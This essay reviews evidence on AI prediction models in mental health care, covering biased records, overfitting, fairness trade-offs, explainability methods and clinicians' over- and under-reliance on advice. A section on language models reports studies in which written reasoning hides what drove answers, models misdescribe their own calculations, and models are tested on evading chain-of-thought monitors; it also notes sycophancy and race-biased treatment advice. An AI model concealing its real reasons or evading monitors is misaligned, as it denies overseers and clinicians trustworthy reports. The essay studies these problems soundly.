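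Collecting more records only makes the wrong answer more precise. With 1,000 people, group B's figure of 4% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. With a million people the margin shrinks to about 0.04 points, but the figure is still 4%, because staff still miss 60% of the cases. The records contain only the product of two unknown quantities:

recorded rate = true rate × share of cases recorded

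A recorded rate of 4% could mean a true rate of 10% with 40% of cases recorded, or a true rate of 4% with every case recorded. The records do not show which is correct. Testing the model on records the developers set aside will not reveal missing cases, because those records have the same gaps, and the model will appear perfectly calibrated. Testing it at a second hospital will not reveal them either if staff there record cases in the same way.

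Hiding each person's group from the model would help only if nothing else in the record, such as an address, revealed it. The model would then predict 6% for everyone, which is too low but at least the same for every group.

Researchers need information from outside the records to correct the figures. They could contact a random sample of people in each group and ask about self-harm directly, although some people would not disclose it. If they found that the records held 40% of group B's cases, they could divide the recorded rate of 4% by 0.4 to get the true rate of 10%. Individual predictions are harder to correct. If staff record only the most serious injuries in group B, the model will learn the warning signs of serious injury and miss those of other self-harm.

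Language models, which learn mainly from text, can also treat groups differently. Morgado describes a 2025 study that gave four models the same psychiatric cases while varying the patient's race. The models proposed worse treatment when the case indicated that the patient was African American, but their diagnoses changed little, so checking diagnostic accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

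### When a model meets new patients

A model can have sound inputs, labels and records and still fail in a new clinic. In *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, Meehan, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reviewed two decades of research on predicting the onset, course and treatment of psychiatric disorders. They found 308 models and rated 94.5% at high risk of bias, meaning flaws in the design or analysis could have inflated the reported accuracy.

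The most common flaw was having too few outcomes for the number of predictors considered. If 40 patients in a study relapse and the researchers test ten possible predictors, they have four relapses per predictor. That was about the median in the review, but a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten. With so few relapses, some predictors will match them by chance, and the model will be fitted to these coincidences as if they were real patterns, a problem called overfitting.

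External validation exposes overfitting by testing a model on new patients, but researchers had tried it on only 20.1% of the models. Meehan and colleagues could compare accuracy in the original and new patients for 49 of these, and 38 were less accurate in the new patients. Only 22.1% of the models had been tested for calibration, and only one had been studied in practice.

Meehan and colleagues acknowledge that their rating method may be too harsh, because a single serious flaw puts a model in the high-risk category and some of the criteria suit older statistical methods better than machine learning. This weakens the 94.5% figure, but not the finding that four in five models had never been independently tested. Their search also ended in 2020, but practice has changed slowly since. Among 22 studies from 2022 and 2023, Costa and colleagues found four that used external data and five that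 reported no test on separate patients.

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a prediction model can lose its accuracy. The study used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients and 217 possible predictors, to predict who would be in remission after four weeks. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 50% by chance.

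| Patients used to test the model | Average balanced accuracy | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients who were used to build it | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 54% | 2 of 5 |

The drop from 72% to 60% reflects overfitting, but the further drop to 54% has another cause, because a model that had learned only coincidences would also have failed on other patients in its own trial. The trials covered different kinds of patients, including teenagers, older adults and people in a first episode, but the models transferred poorly even between the most similar trials. The researchers suggest that the data may have lacked important facts, such as patients' social circumstances, or that outcomes depend on how each trial recruited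 and treated people. Everyone in a trial goes through the same procedures, so a model built on that trial cannot learn what difference they make. A model built on four pooled trials has only four sets of procedures to learn from, even with more than a thousand patients.

In PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), Adam Chekroud compares small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, the earliest tests in people, after which many promising drugs fail. Chekroud co-founded a company that matches patients with treatments, so he had reason to hope for a better result.

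Some models do transfer to new patients. *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* (Richter, Emden and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates depression severity from five measures: general functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, physical complaints and emotional abuse in childhood. It was tested on nine other groups of patients, mostly in Germany. Its predictions correlated with the patients' scores at 0.60 on average and 0.48 at worst. Simple, well-established measures may transfer better than hundreds of miscellaneous ones. But this model estimated how depressed people were at the time, partly from measures that overlap with depression. It did not predict who would benefit from a drug, which is much harder.

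A clinic only needs a model that works for its own patients. Chekroud and colleagues suggest testing a model on later patients in the health system that produced it, which avoids moving it to a new setting. Meehan and colleagues recommend that researchers adjust existing models to local patients before building new ones. If a model predicts an average risk of 6% and only 3% of a clinic's patients have the outcome, the clinic can scale the predictions down. Scaling does not change the ranking of patients, and it relies on good local records. In the example of groups A and B, adjusting the model to the hospital's records would reproduce the false figures of 8% and 4%.

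### Values built into a model

*Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* argues that an algorithm's output always reflects human values, because its makers must decide what to predict, whose data to collect and which errors matter most. Supporters often call algorithms objective, and the paper accepts this in one sense, since developers can publish an algorithm's data, method and performance for anyone to inspect.

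In the schizophrenia trials, the proportion of patients who had a good outcome depended heavily on how it was defined. Symptoms fell by at least a quarter in 54% of patients, but by at least half in only 20%. The researchers used remission criteria as their main outcome, and 34% of patients met them. A model trained on the first definition would therefore classify many patients as successes who would be failures under the second. The right definition depends on how much improvement makes a drug's side effects worth bearing, which data cannot settle.

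Collecting data involves similar choices. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* describes hypothetical developers with a fixed budget who find that data on depressed men cost more than data on depressed women. Collecting mostly women's data would give them a larger dataset and higher overall accuracy, but the model would work less well for men. If they instead collected data on equal numbers of men and women, the model would perform more evenly across the sexes but be less accurate on average.

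The developers must choose a threshold of estimated risk above which the model flags a patient. Depression is more common in women than in men, so using the same threshold for everyone will usually produce different sensitivity and specificity for each sex. Developers can make these rates equal by setting different thresholds, but then a man and a woman with the same estimated risk may get different results. Both policies can be defended as fair, but in ordinary circumstances no model can satisfy both.

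Value judgements do not make a model's output arbitrary, and clinicians make them too. A psychiatrist who admits a patient "to be safe" has decided that a needless admission is better than a missed suicide. But the psychiatrist can discuss that decision with the patient, whereas a developer usually sets one threshold for everyone in advance. Software can leave some of these choices open by showing a probability instead of a yes or no. It can also ask what the patient cares about, as PETRUSHKA does with side effects, although its developers still decided how much side effects should count.

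### Testing clinicians in the same way

Clinicians' own impressions rarely undergo any of these tests. One psychiatrist told Buhr and colleagues that it was possible to diagnose 80% of depressed patients as soon as they walked through the door, and perhaps 90% once they began to speak. The psychiatrist described this as experience that software might copy, but cited no test of it.

Even if the 80% is correct, it is only the sensitivity, the share of depressed patients whom the psychiatrist recognises as depressed. People without depression may often look depressed too, and these false alarms would make up a larger share of the psychiatrist's first impressions of depression in a general practice, where fewer patients are depressed. The psychiatrist may also have read the referral letter before forming an impression.

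It would therefore be inconsistent to reject a model as unvalidated and then rely on an equally untested impression. But the lack of validation for a clinician's judgement is not evidence for the model, and neither deserves deference if both are untested. Pierotti and Cremaschi recommend treating a model's output as a provisional hypothesis, and the same advice suits a clinician's first impression. One reason for more caution with software is that a model's blind spot affects patients at every clinic that uses it, whereas a psychiatrist's affects only that psychiatrist's patients.

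A fair comparison would have the clinician and the model predict the same outcome, for the same patients, over the same period, before anyone knows what happened. The clinician would give a percentage, because nobody can check the calibration of "moderate risk". People who had seen neither prediction would then determine the outcomes, in part by contacting a random sample of patients so that gaps in the records did not distort the results. The researchers would report accuracy and calibration separately for different groups of patients. Morgado wants software re-validated regularly as patients and practice change, and clinicians' judgements could be re-validated too.

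Such tests are harder to run when the outcome is rare. Meehan and colleagues cite a recommendation that a validation study include more than 100 people who have the outcome. If 2% of patients die by suicide within a year, the study would need more than 5,000 patients. A large health service could test its model on that many patients, and its clinicians as a group, but no individual psychiatrist could record that many predictions. Common outcomes require far fewer patients. If half of a clinic's depressed patients are still depressed after three months, a little over 200 patients would be enough, and a busy clinician could record that many predictions within a year or two.

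## Does it matter if nobody can say why the machine recommends something?

A model can pass all of these tests even if a clinician cannot say why it gave a particular patient a high score. This can happen for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Developers sometimes claim a model as a trade secret, as Babic, Cohen and Savulescu note in *Justifiability and AI* (2026). Publishing the model or letting outsiders inspect it would help in these cases. Other models are public, but the people who use them lack the training to understand them. A statistician can follow REACH VET's equation, but a psychiatrist who has never studied logistic regression may need a course first. The hardest cases are models too large for anyone to follow, including the people who built them. A neural network, which passes data through many layers of simple calculations, can contain millions of adjustable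 numbers. Even with training and access to the published model, nobody could trace how those numbers combined to produce one patient's score.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, take this classification from Jenna Burrell and focus on size and complexity, as most of the debate does. Developers of complex models often cannot explain how training produced the final numbers either. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) write in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that tiny changes to the training data, or even to the order of the cases, can produce a different model.

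### Simple models and explanations added afterwards

The most direct way to avoid opacity is to use a model that people can inspect. Imagine an equation that starts at −5, adds 1.5 for a suicide attempt in the past year and 0.8 for a recent discharge from hospital, and converts the total into a probability. A patient with both has a total of −2.7, which is a risk of 6.3%. If the patient explains that the recorded attempt was really an accident, the clinician can take off the 1.5 and see the risk fall to 1.5%. (These numbers are invented.)

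Developers who want to keep a complex model can add a second program that produces explanations afterwards. One widely used program, LIME, fits a simple equation that gives roughly the same answers as the complex model for patients similar to the one in question. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu compare this to a straight line that touches a curve at one point and moves away from it elsewhere. If a model gives high scores to people who sleep either very little or very long, LIME's equation would show that more sleep lowers the score of a patient who sleeps four hours and raises the score of one who sleeps twelve. Each explanation would be correct for that patient but wrong for the model as a whole.

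SHAP, another common program, divides the credit for a score among the facts in the record. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

| Facts in the record | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| Recent discharge only | 4% |
| Past suicide attempt only | 6% |
| Both | 12% |

For a patient with both, the attempt adds 4 points to the risk if SHAP counts it first and 8 if SHAP counts the discharge first, so SHAP assigns the attempt the average, 6 points. The discharge gets 4 by the same rule, and the two add up to the full 10-point rise. Without the attempt, the risk would be 8 points lower, rather than the 6 a clinician might infer, because the attempt also makes the discharge count for more.

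Whether anyone needs such programs depends on how much less accurate a simple model would be. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), expect the loss of accuracy to be small when the data are a modest number of meaningful facts, and larger with images or genetic sequences. A simple model may lose little accuracy in predicting suicide from health records, since Spittal and colleagues found that machine-learning models did no better than the older checklists. Speech, video and free text are harder to reduce to a short list of facts.

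### What a clinician loses without reasons

A clinician who cannot see a model's reasons may miss its mistakes. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model trained on pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as less likely to die. They had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the score to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. A suicide model could similarly underestimate the risk for patients whom a service watches closely after an attempt.

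Inspecting the model can catch this mistake, but so could a clear account of what it predicts. The pneumonia model correctly estimated patients' risk of dying under the hospitals' usual care, and the danger came from reading it as their risk without that care.

Patients may want reasons too, especially when a model helps to decide who gets something scarce. The algorithm that allocated therapy in northern England used employment status and ethnicity, and a patient offered self-help might object to the use of either if they knew. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) argues that procedural fairness requires explanations when AI allocates medical resources. Babic, Gerke and colleagues are sceptical of after-the-fact explanations, but they agree that a model for allocating dialysis machines should be simple enough to inspect, even if it is somewhat less accurate. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*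 (2026) raises a similar worry about withdrawing treatment, noting that disputes often arise because doctors have not made clear whether they think the treatment is hopeless or are rationing it. A detained psychiatric patient has at least as strong a claim to reasons, since it is hard to challenge a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

Opacity also makes disagreements harder to settle. For example, a patient may have a low score when the clinician knows that the patient's partner left yesterday. The clinician has grounds to raise the estimate if the model had no access to that fact, but would be counting it twice if the model had already included it. A dated list of the information that went into the score would usually be enough to resolve this, without a full explanation of how the model reached it. The maker of even a very complex model can supply such a list.

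### Relying on a tested model

Durán and Jongsma argue that a physician can be justified in believing an opaque model's output if the model gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence comes from outside the model. Developers can check its answers against known solutions and real data, and test whether the results depend on an arbitrary modelling choice. The model's record in use and the judgement of experts also count. Durán and Jongsma doubt that a second program that describes the model can replace this evidence, because someone would still have to show that the description is correct, and the second program may be just as opaque.

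The philosopher Alex London defends a similar position by pointing out that doctors often act on observed patterns without a theory of why they hold. In a passage that *“Just” accuracy?* quotes, he writes that decisions that are "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine." Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century without knowing exactly how it works, and Babic, Cohen and Savulescu make the same point about paracetamol. Convincing theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

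Supporters of this position still see some use for explanations. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, quotes the view that explanation is a way to establish trust and control, not an end in itself. On that view, a hospital should not accept a less accurate model merely because people can understand it.

The comparison with drugs works well when a model has had the same kind of test as a drug. PETRUSHKA was tested in a randomised trial, in which fewer patients stopped their antidepressant when their doctor used the tool. A family doctor can rely on that result without following the calculations, just as most doctors prescribe approved drugs without having studied the trials. Babic, Gerke and colleagues think trust in medical AI should normally work this way, with regulators asking for more clinical trials and fewer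 explanations.

Few models have enough evidence behind them to justify that kind of trust. Meehan and colleagues found only one psychiatric prediction model that anyone had studied in practice. Babic, Gerke and colleagues reported in 2021 that most medical AI devices on the American market got there because their manufacturers showed they were equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. An accuracy study is also weaker evidence than a drug trial, because it does not show that patients do better when clinicians use the model.

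Unlike the contents of a tablet, the accuracy of even a well-tested model can change from one hospital to another, depending on the patients and the record-keeping. Durán and Jongsma mention IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatment, which was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A model's mistakes may also be harder to notice than a drug's failure. A patient whose antidepressant fails usually feels no better after some weeks, and the doctor can try another. A mistaken risk score may leave no sign, since most people with high scores would not have attempted suicide anyway.

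Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, suggest that medical AI is more like an X-ray machine than a drug. Only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because operators need to understand it well enough to recognise and control its failures. Cinà and colleagues also point out that trials are slow and expensive, so developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before testing them on patients. Explanations are useful for this even if they are sometimes wrong, because the remaining models would still go through a trial.

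Durán and Jongsma accept that a good reason to believe a prediction may not be a good enough reason to act on it. In their example, a reliable model predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both put safety first. A clinician with an accurate suicide score likewise still has to decide whether to phone the patient, offer treatment or consider detention.

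### Explanations that may not fit the patient

After-the-fact explanations come from a second program that learns to match the model's outputs, so the reasons it gives need not be the ones that produced those outputs. Babic, Gerke and colleagues think these explanations often give people only the feeling of understanding a model, or "ersatz understanding." A tiny change in the input, such as a few pixels in an image, can also produce a very different explanation. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which such programs generated reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

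Radiologists can check some explanations by eye, such as heat maps that colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study of chest X-rays in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) questioned whether these methods can explain individual results. Their argument, as McCradden and colleagues report it, was that no reliable computational method can tell whether an explanation is specific to the patient or reflects how the model works in general. McCradden and colleagues think this is especially troubling in psychiatry. If a model diagnoses a collapsed lung and the heat map highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor can see that something has gone wrong. But if the explanation for a high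 suicide risk is "history of suicidality," nobody can check in the same way whether this history is contributing to the patient's present state.

Cinà and colleagues reply that health records are easier to interpret than images in one respect. A single pixel means nothing, and highlighting a kidney in an image does not prove that the model detected a kidney. A glucose reading has a definite meaning, so a doctor who learns that it drove a prediction can judge whether that makes sense. "History of suicidality" also has a fairly clear meaning, and a clinician can ask the patient whether the record is right.

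This reply answers only part of the objection. A clinician who reads "history of suicidality" could doubt whether the model really used that history, and whether the history matters for this patient today. The clinic can investigate the first doubt by removing the entry from a copy of the record and running the model again, and Babic, Gerke and colleagues recommend letting users try such variations. If the score stays high, the model may still have used the history, because an old safety plan or a past admission can carry much the same information. Testing the software can't resolve the second doubt, because it is about the patient.

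The explanation is also too plausible to help much in catching mistakes. A history of suicidality would seem a sensible reason for almost any high score, including a wrong one. A strange explanation is more useful because it gives the clinician something to investigate.

Hatherley and colleagues nevertheless defend imperfect explanations. They argue that scientists learn from models they know are simplified, and that a rough explanation can help a doctor predict how a change in the patient's data would change the output. They cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists working with AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. It would be hard to repeat that study for suicide risk because there is no lesion to point to.

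### Clinicians' reasons can be opaque too

Clinicians cannot always say what led them to a judgement either, and may work out their reasons afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues observe that experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their conclusions, yet other people confidently rely on them. The psychiatrist who reported recognising most depressed patients as they came through the door might struggle to list the signs. If a hospital rejects software because its explanations are put together afterwards, it should have the same doubts about much of what clinicians write in the notes.

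Babic, Cohen and Savulescu conclude that people should ask whether a decision is justified and worry less about what caused it. They compare this to an American appeals court, which examines the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and does not normally look for the judge's private motives. If a patient is low on the waiting list for a kidney, the hospital should be able to defend that position by citing factors such as medical need and the chance of success. They think people, not software, should provide this defence.

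Their proposal suits rules for sharing out treatment, because people can debate whether a rule is fair. It helps less with a single prediction. The best reason to believe that a patient has a 12% risk may be that the model produced that figure and its figures have been accurate for similar patients, so trusting the prediction still depends on testing the model.

In practice, a clinician still differs from a risk score because the patient can argue with the clinician. If a psychiatrist wants to admit someone because they live alone, the patient can reply that a sister is coming to stay. If the psychiatrist then changes the plan, they were probably relying on the stated reason, but if they immediately find another, they may have been relying on something else. With a risk score, a clinician can change the relevant fact and see what happens to the score. Patients can argue with a chatbot too,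 but its answers may not show how it works, even if they seem to.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A clinician might read a page about a patient's symptoms, past treatment and preferences, then a recommendation that seems to follow from it. This looks more like a colleague's reasoning than a list of SHAP values does, but it may leave out what determined the recommendation.

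In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages may not apply to current software. In mental health care, the hint could be a tentative diagnosis in a referral letter. A model might adopt that diagnosis but justify it entirely from the symptoms, and the clinician would mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

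Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of its answer with its internal calculations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, but when asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The same technique gave a more encouraging result with a medical question, which described a pregnant patient and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. Some of the model's internal activity corresponded to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and when the researchers suppressed that activity, the model suggested a different symptom. The technique takes expert work and reveals only part of the calculation, so a clinician could not use it during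 an appointment.

Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot solve the problem without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that it was much harder for models to hide what they were doing when a task required them to write out the steps. Planning a change of medication around several illnesses and existing drugs may require this. A model can probably name the likely diagnosis in a short, typical case without written steps, so it may settle on an answer first and write the supporting argument afterwards.

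A clinician can still judge the model's argument, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. They can check that each fact is in the record, that nothing important has been left out, and that the facts support the recommendation. These checks will catch an invented symptom or a dangerous drug combination. They may not catch a hidden influence such as race, because a model can write a sensible argument for either of two treatments. To detect the influence of race, someone has to submit the same case with only the patient's race changed, as researchers did in the study that Morgado describes.

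## Do clinicians trust these recommendations too much or too little?

Appropriate reliance means following good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. Clinicians can fail to do this by trusting recommendations too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. According to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, people show this aversion particularly after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, partly because they expect machines to be perfect. Other experiments have found algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

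### Why agreement proves little

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject a language model's advice on 21 fictional patients. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. The table includes all the decisions and counts 50 missing answers as rejections.

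| | Recommendation correct | Recommendation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 568 | 374 | 942 |
| Rejected | 112 | 374 | 486 |
| Total | 680 | 748 | 1,428 |

These clinicians trusted the recommendations too little in some cases and too much in others. They rejected 16% of the correct recommendations and accepted half of the wrong ones, even though they learned after each case whether the advice had been right.

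Their overall agreement rate of 66% does not show either error. A clinician with perfect judgement would have accepted only the 48% of recommendations that were correct, but would accept 95% if the software were right 95% of the time.

Clinicians can accept recommendations exactly as often as the software is right and still misjudge some of them. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right. One clinician accepts those 90 and rejects the other ten. Another accepts 81 of the right ones and nine of the wrong ones. Both agree with the software 90% of the time, but the second has wrongly rejected nine recommendations and wrongly accepted nine others.

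In the trial of stepped care in northern England, about 90% of decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation, which may reflect good advice, deference or both. Similarly, physicians in Utah's prescribing pilot could reach the required agreement rate of over 98% by approving every request without reading it. To detect this, the state would have to include some requests that it knew the software should have refused.

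A language model's answer can also match a clinician's view because that view influenced the answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's tentative diagnosis can steer a model towards a wrong answer, which then seems to confirm the diagnosis.

Developers sometimes count acceptance of a recommendation as a success in itself. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) report in *SimClinician* that adding a confirmation step to diagnostic software raised acceptance by 23% in a simulation without human participants. This increase would help patients only if the additional diagnoses accepted were correct.

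A clinician who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it, so accepting one isn't always automation bias. To identify automation bias, researchers also need to know how clinicians decide without advice.

### Experiments on mental health decisions

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios based on five cases. Five scenarios had no recommendation, eight had a good one and four had a bad one. The researchers wrote the recommendations but presented them as the output of machine-learning models. One bad recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

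Five experienced psychopharmacologists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score was the experts' most common rating of the drug the clinician chose.

| Who chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without a recommendation | 0.36 |
| Clinicians with a good recommendation | 0.38 |
| Clinicians with a bad recommendation | 0.30 |
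| The simulated software alone | 0.67 |

Bad recommendations significantly worsened the clinicians' choices, but good ones did not significantly improve them. Over all 12 scenarios with a recommendation, the clinicians scored the same as they did without one. Taken at face value, a bad recommendation lowered their score by 0.058 points and a good one raised it by 0.027, so the software would have to be right about 68% of the time for these clinicians to score as well with it as without it.

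By the experts' standard, the clinicians would have done much better if they had accepted the first recommendation every time, even though a third of the recommendations were bad. Some bad advice misled them, but they erred more by ignoring good advice. That conclusion depends on the experts being right. All five came from the northeastern United States, and nobody can know which drug would have helped an imaginary patient.

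Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Clinicians who reported greater familiarity were more confident but made less accurate choices. They also rated the recommendations as more helpful, even though they used them less.

Goh and colleagues found that physicians in general medicine similarly failed to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians working without it.

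In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 420 American primary care physicians a written case of possible depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The physicians first judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or, in the ADHD case, a referral. They then read about an AI tool, saw a randomly assigned recommendation, and judged the patient again.

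| First decision | AI recommendation | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to treat or refer | Not to treat or refer | 18% | 6% |
| Not to treat or refer | Treat or refer | 67% | 27% |
| Treat or refer | Treat or refer | 5% | 7% |
| Treat or refer | Not to treat or refer | 22% | 27% |

Physicians changed their decisions most often when the AI recommended action they had decided against. Some would have changed their minds anyway, since 18% of those who had decided against action changed their decision even though the AI agreed with them. Allowing for such changes, disagreement from the AI moved almost 50% of physicians towards action but only 17% away from it. The first figure has a wide margin of error, but the effect was clearly large.

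An antidepressant or a referral may have seemed a modest step, and Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians may also fear liability if they ignore explicit advice to act. The result may not apply to a recommendation to detain someone, which burdens the patient much more.

The physicians were poor judges of how much the AI had influenced them. About 27% of those it contradicted said they would have decided differently without it, regardless of the direction of its advice. But the AI actually influenced their decisions far more in one direction than the other.

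Because the cases had no agreed right answer, Ryan and colleagues measured how much the recommendations influenced clinicians, not whether they led to errors. A doctor who reassesses a depressed patient after a prompt may have used the software well.

In a Canadian experiment, researchers tested whether calling advice AI-generated changes what psychiatrists think of it. The 83 participants, mostly residents and the rest psychiatrists, read notes from four visits by a fictional patient with depression and social anxiety, along with a summary and a treatment recommendation for each visit. The researchers told one group that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations and the other that the patient's psychiatrist had written them, but the text was identical. Two summaries and two recommendations were faulty. For instance, one recommendation was to lower the dose of a drug on which the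 patient was improving.

The psychiatrists rated good recommendations 3.6 out of 5 on average when they believed a colleague had written them, and 3.1 when they believed AI had. They rated bad recommendations about 1.8 under either label. This suggests that they undervalued good advice when it was labelled as AI's, but recognised bad advice whatever the label. However, the difference between the label's effects on good and bad advice was not statistically significant.

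The faulty summaries were harder to recognise. They scored about 3.0, compared with 3.6 for the sound ones. One left out the patient's side effects and major sources of stress, and a reader could notice the omission only by checking the full note. In a clinic, someone who relies on a summary to save time may never open that note.

The Canadian researchers collected ratings but did not ask anyone to choose a treatment. The psychiatrists might have made the same treatment decisions despite giving lower ratings.

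### What makes clinicians follow bad advice

Experiments in radiology and pathology can isolate causes more easily, because experts can usually establish the right answer. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether advice misleads doctors because it comes from a machine. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, including two pieces that were deliberately wrong. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

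Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, while the other doctors did not. The supposed source had no significant effect on the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. Both groups did far worse with wrong advice than with right advice, whether they thought it came from AI or a person. Wrong advice from a colleague can evidently mislead a doctor in much the same way, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice.

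Expertise partly protected doctors from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists always gave the wrong diagnosis, compared with 42% of the other doctors. *Augmentation or erosion* describes another experiment that found the same pattern among 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When the supposed AI suggested the wrong category, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

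Experience can also make doctors reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for disease in the oesophagus disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the software, so a hospital can't assume that its most experienced staff will use a tool best.

Family doctors may gain the most from a tool like PETRUSHKA because they know psychiatric drugs less well than psychiatrists do, but knowing less may also make it harder for them to notice a bad recommendation.

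False reassurance is also dangerous. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormal chest X-rays without AI, but between 21% and 33% when AI wrongly labelled them as normal. A low suicide risk score could similarly lead a clinician to ask fewer questions, though this experiment did not test that.

Experts give more weight to software when they are under time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the specialists repeated the task with estimates from an AI system. In each round, they had only ten seconds for half of the images.

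A standard way to measure a person's reliance on advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, they have given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. On a variant of this measure, the specialists' average weight was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. Shifting towards a number one has just seen is called anchoring. Moving halfway can be sensible if the two estimates are independent and equally good, but the specialists also moved towards inaccurate AI estimates, though less strongly.

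The AI brought the specialists' estimates closer to the truth on average. It did less well when the question was whether at least 25% of the cells were tumour cells, a threshold that matters for a kind of genetic test. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), a specialist changed a right answer to a wrong one that matched the AI's, while in 29 a specialist corrected a wrong answer with the AI's help. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but when they happened under time pressure, the estimates were further from the truth. Some of the changes may have been ordinary variation, since nobody repeated the task without AI for comparison.

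Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, could consult ChatGPT about six written cases. Those who received advice with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

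In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) examined whether clinicians discover from experience that a tool is unreliable. They gave each of 105 physicians 60 fictional patients with the same invented disease. A supposed AI system classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered.

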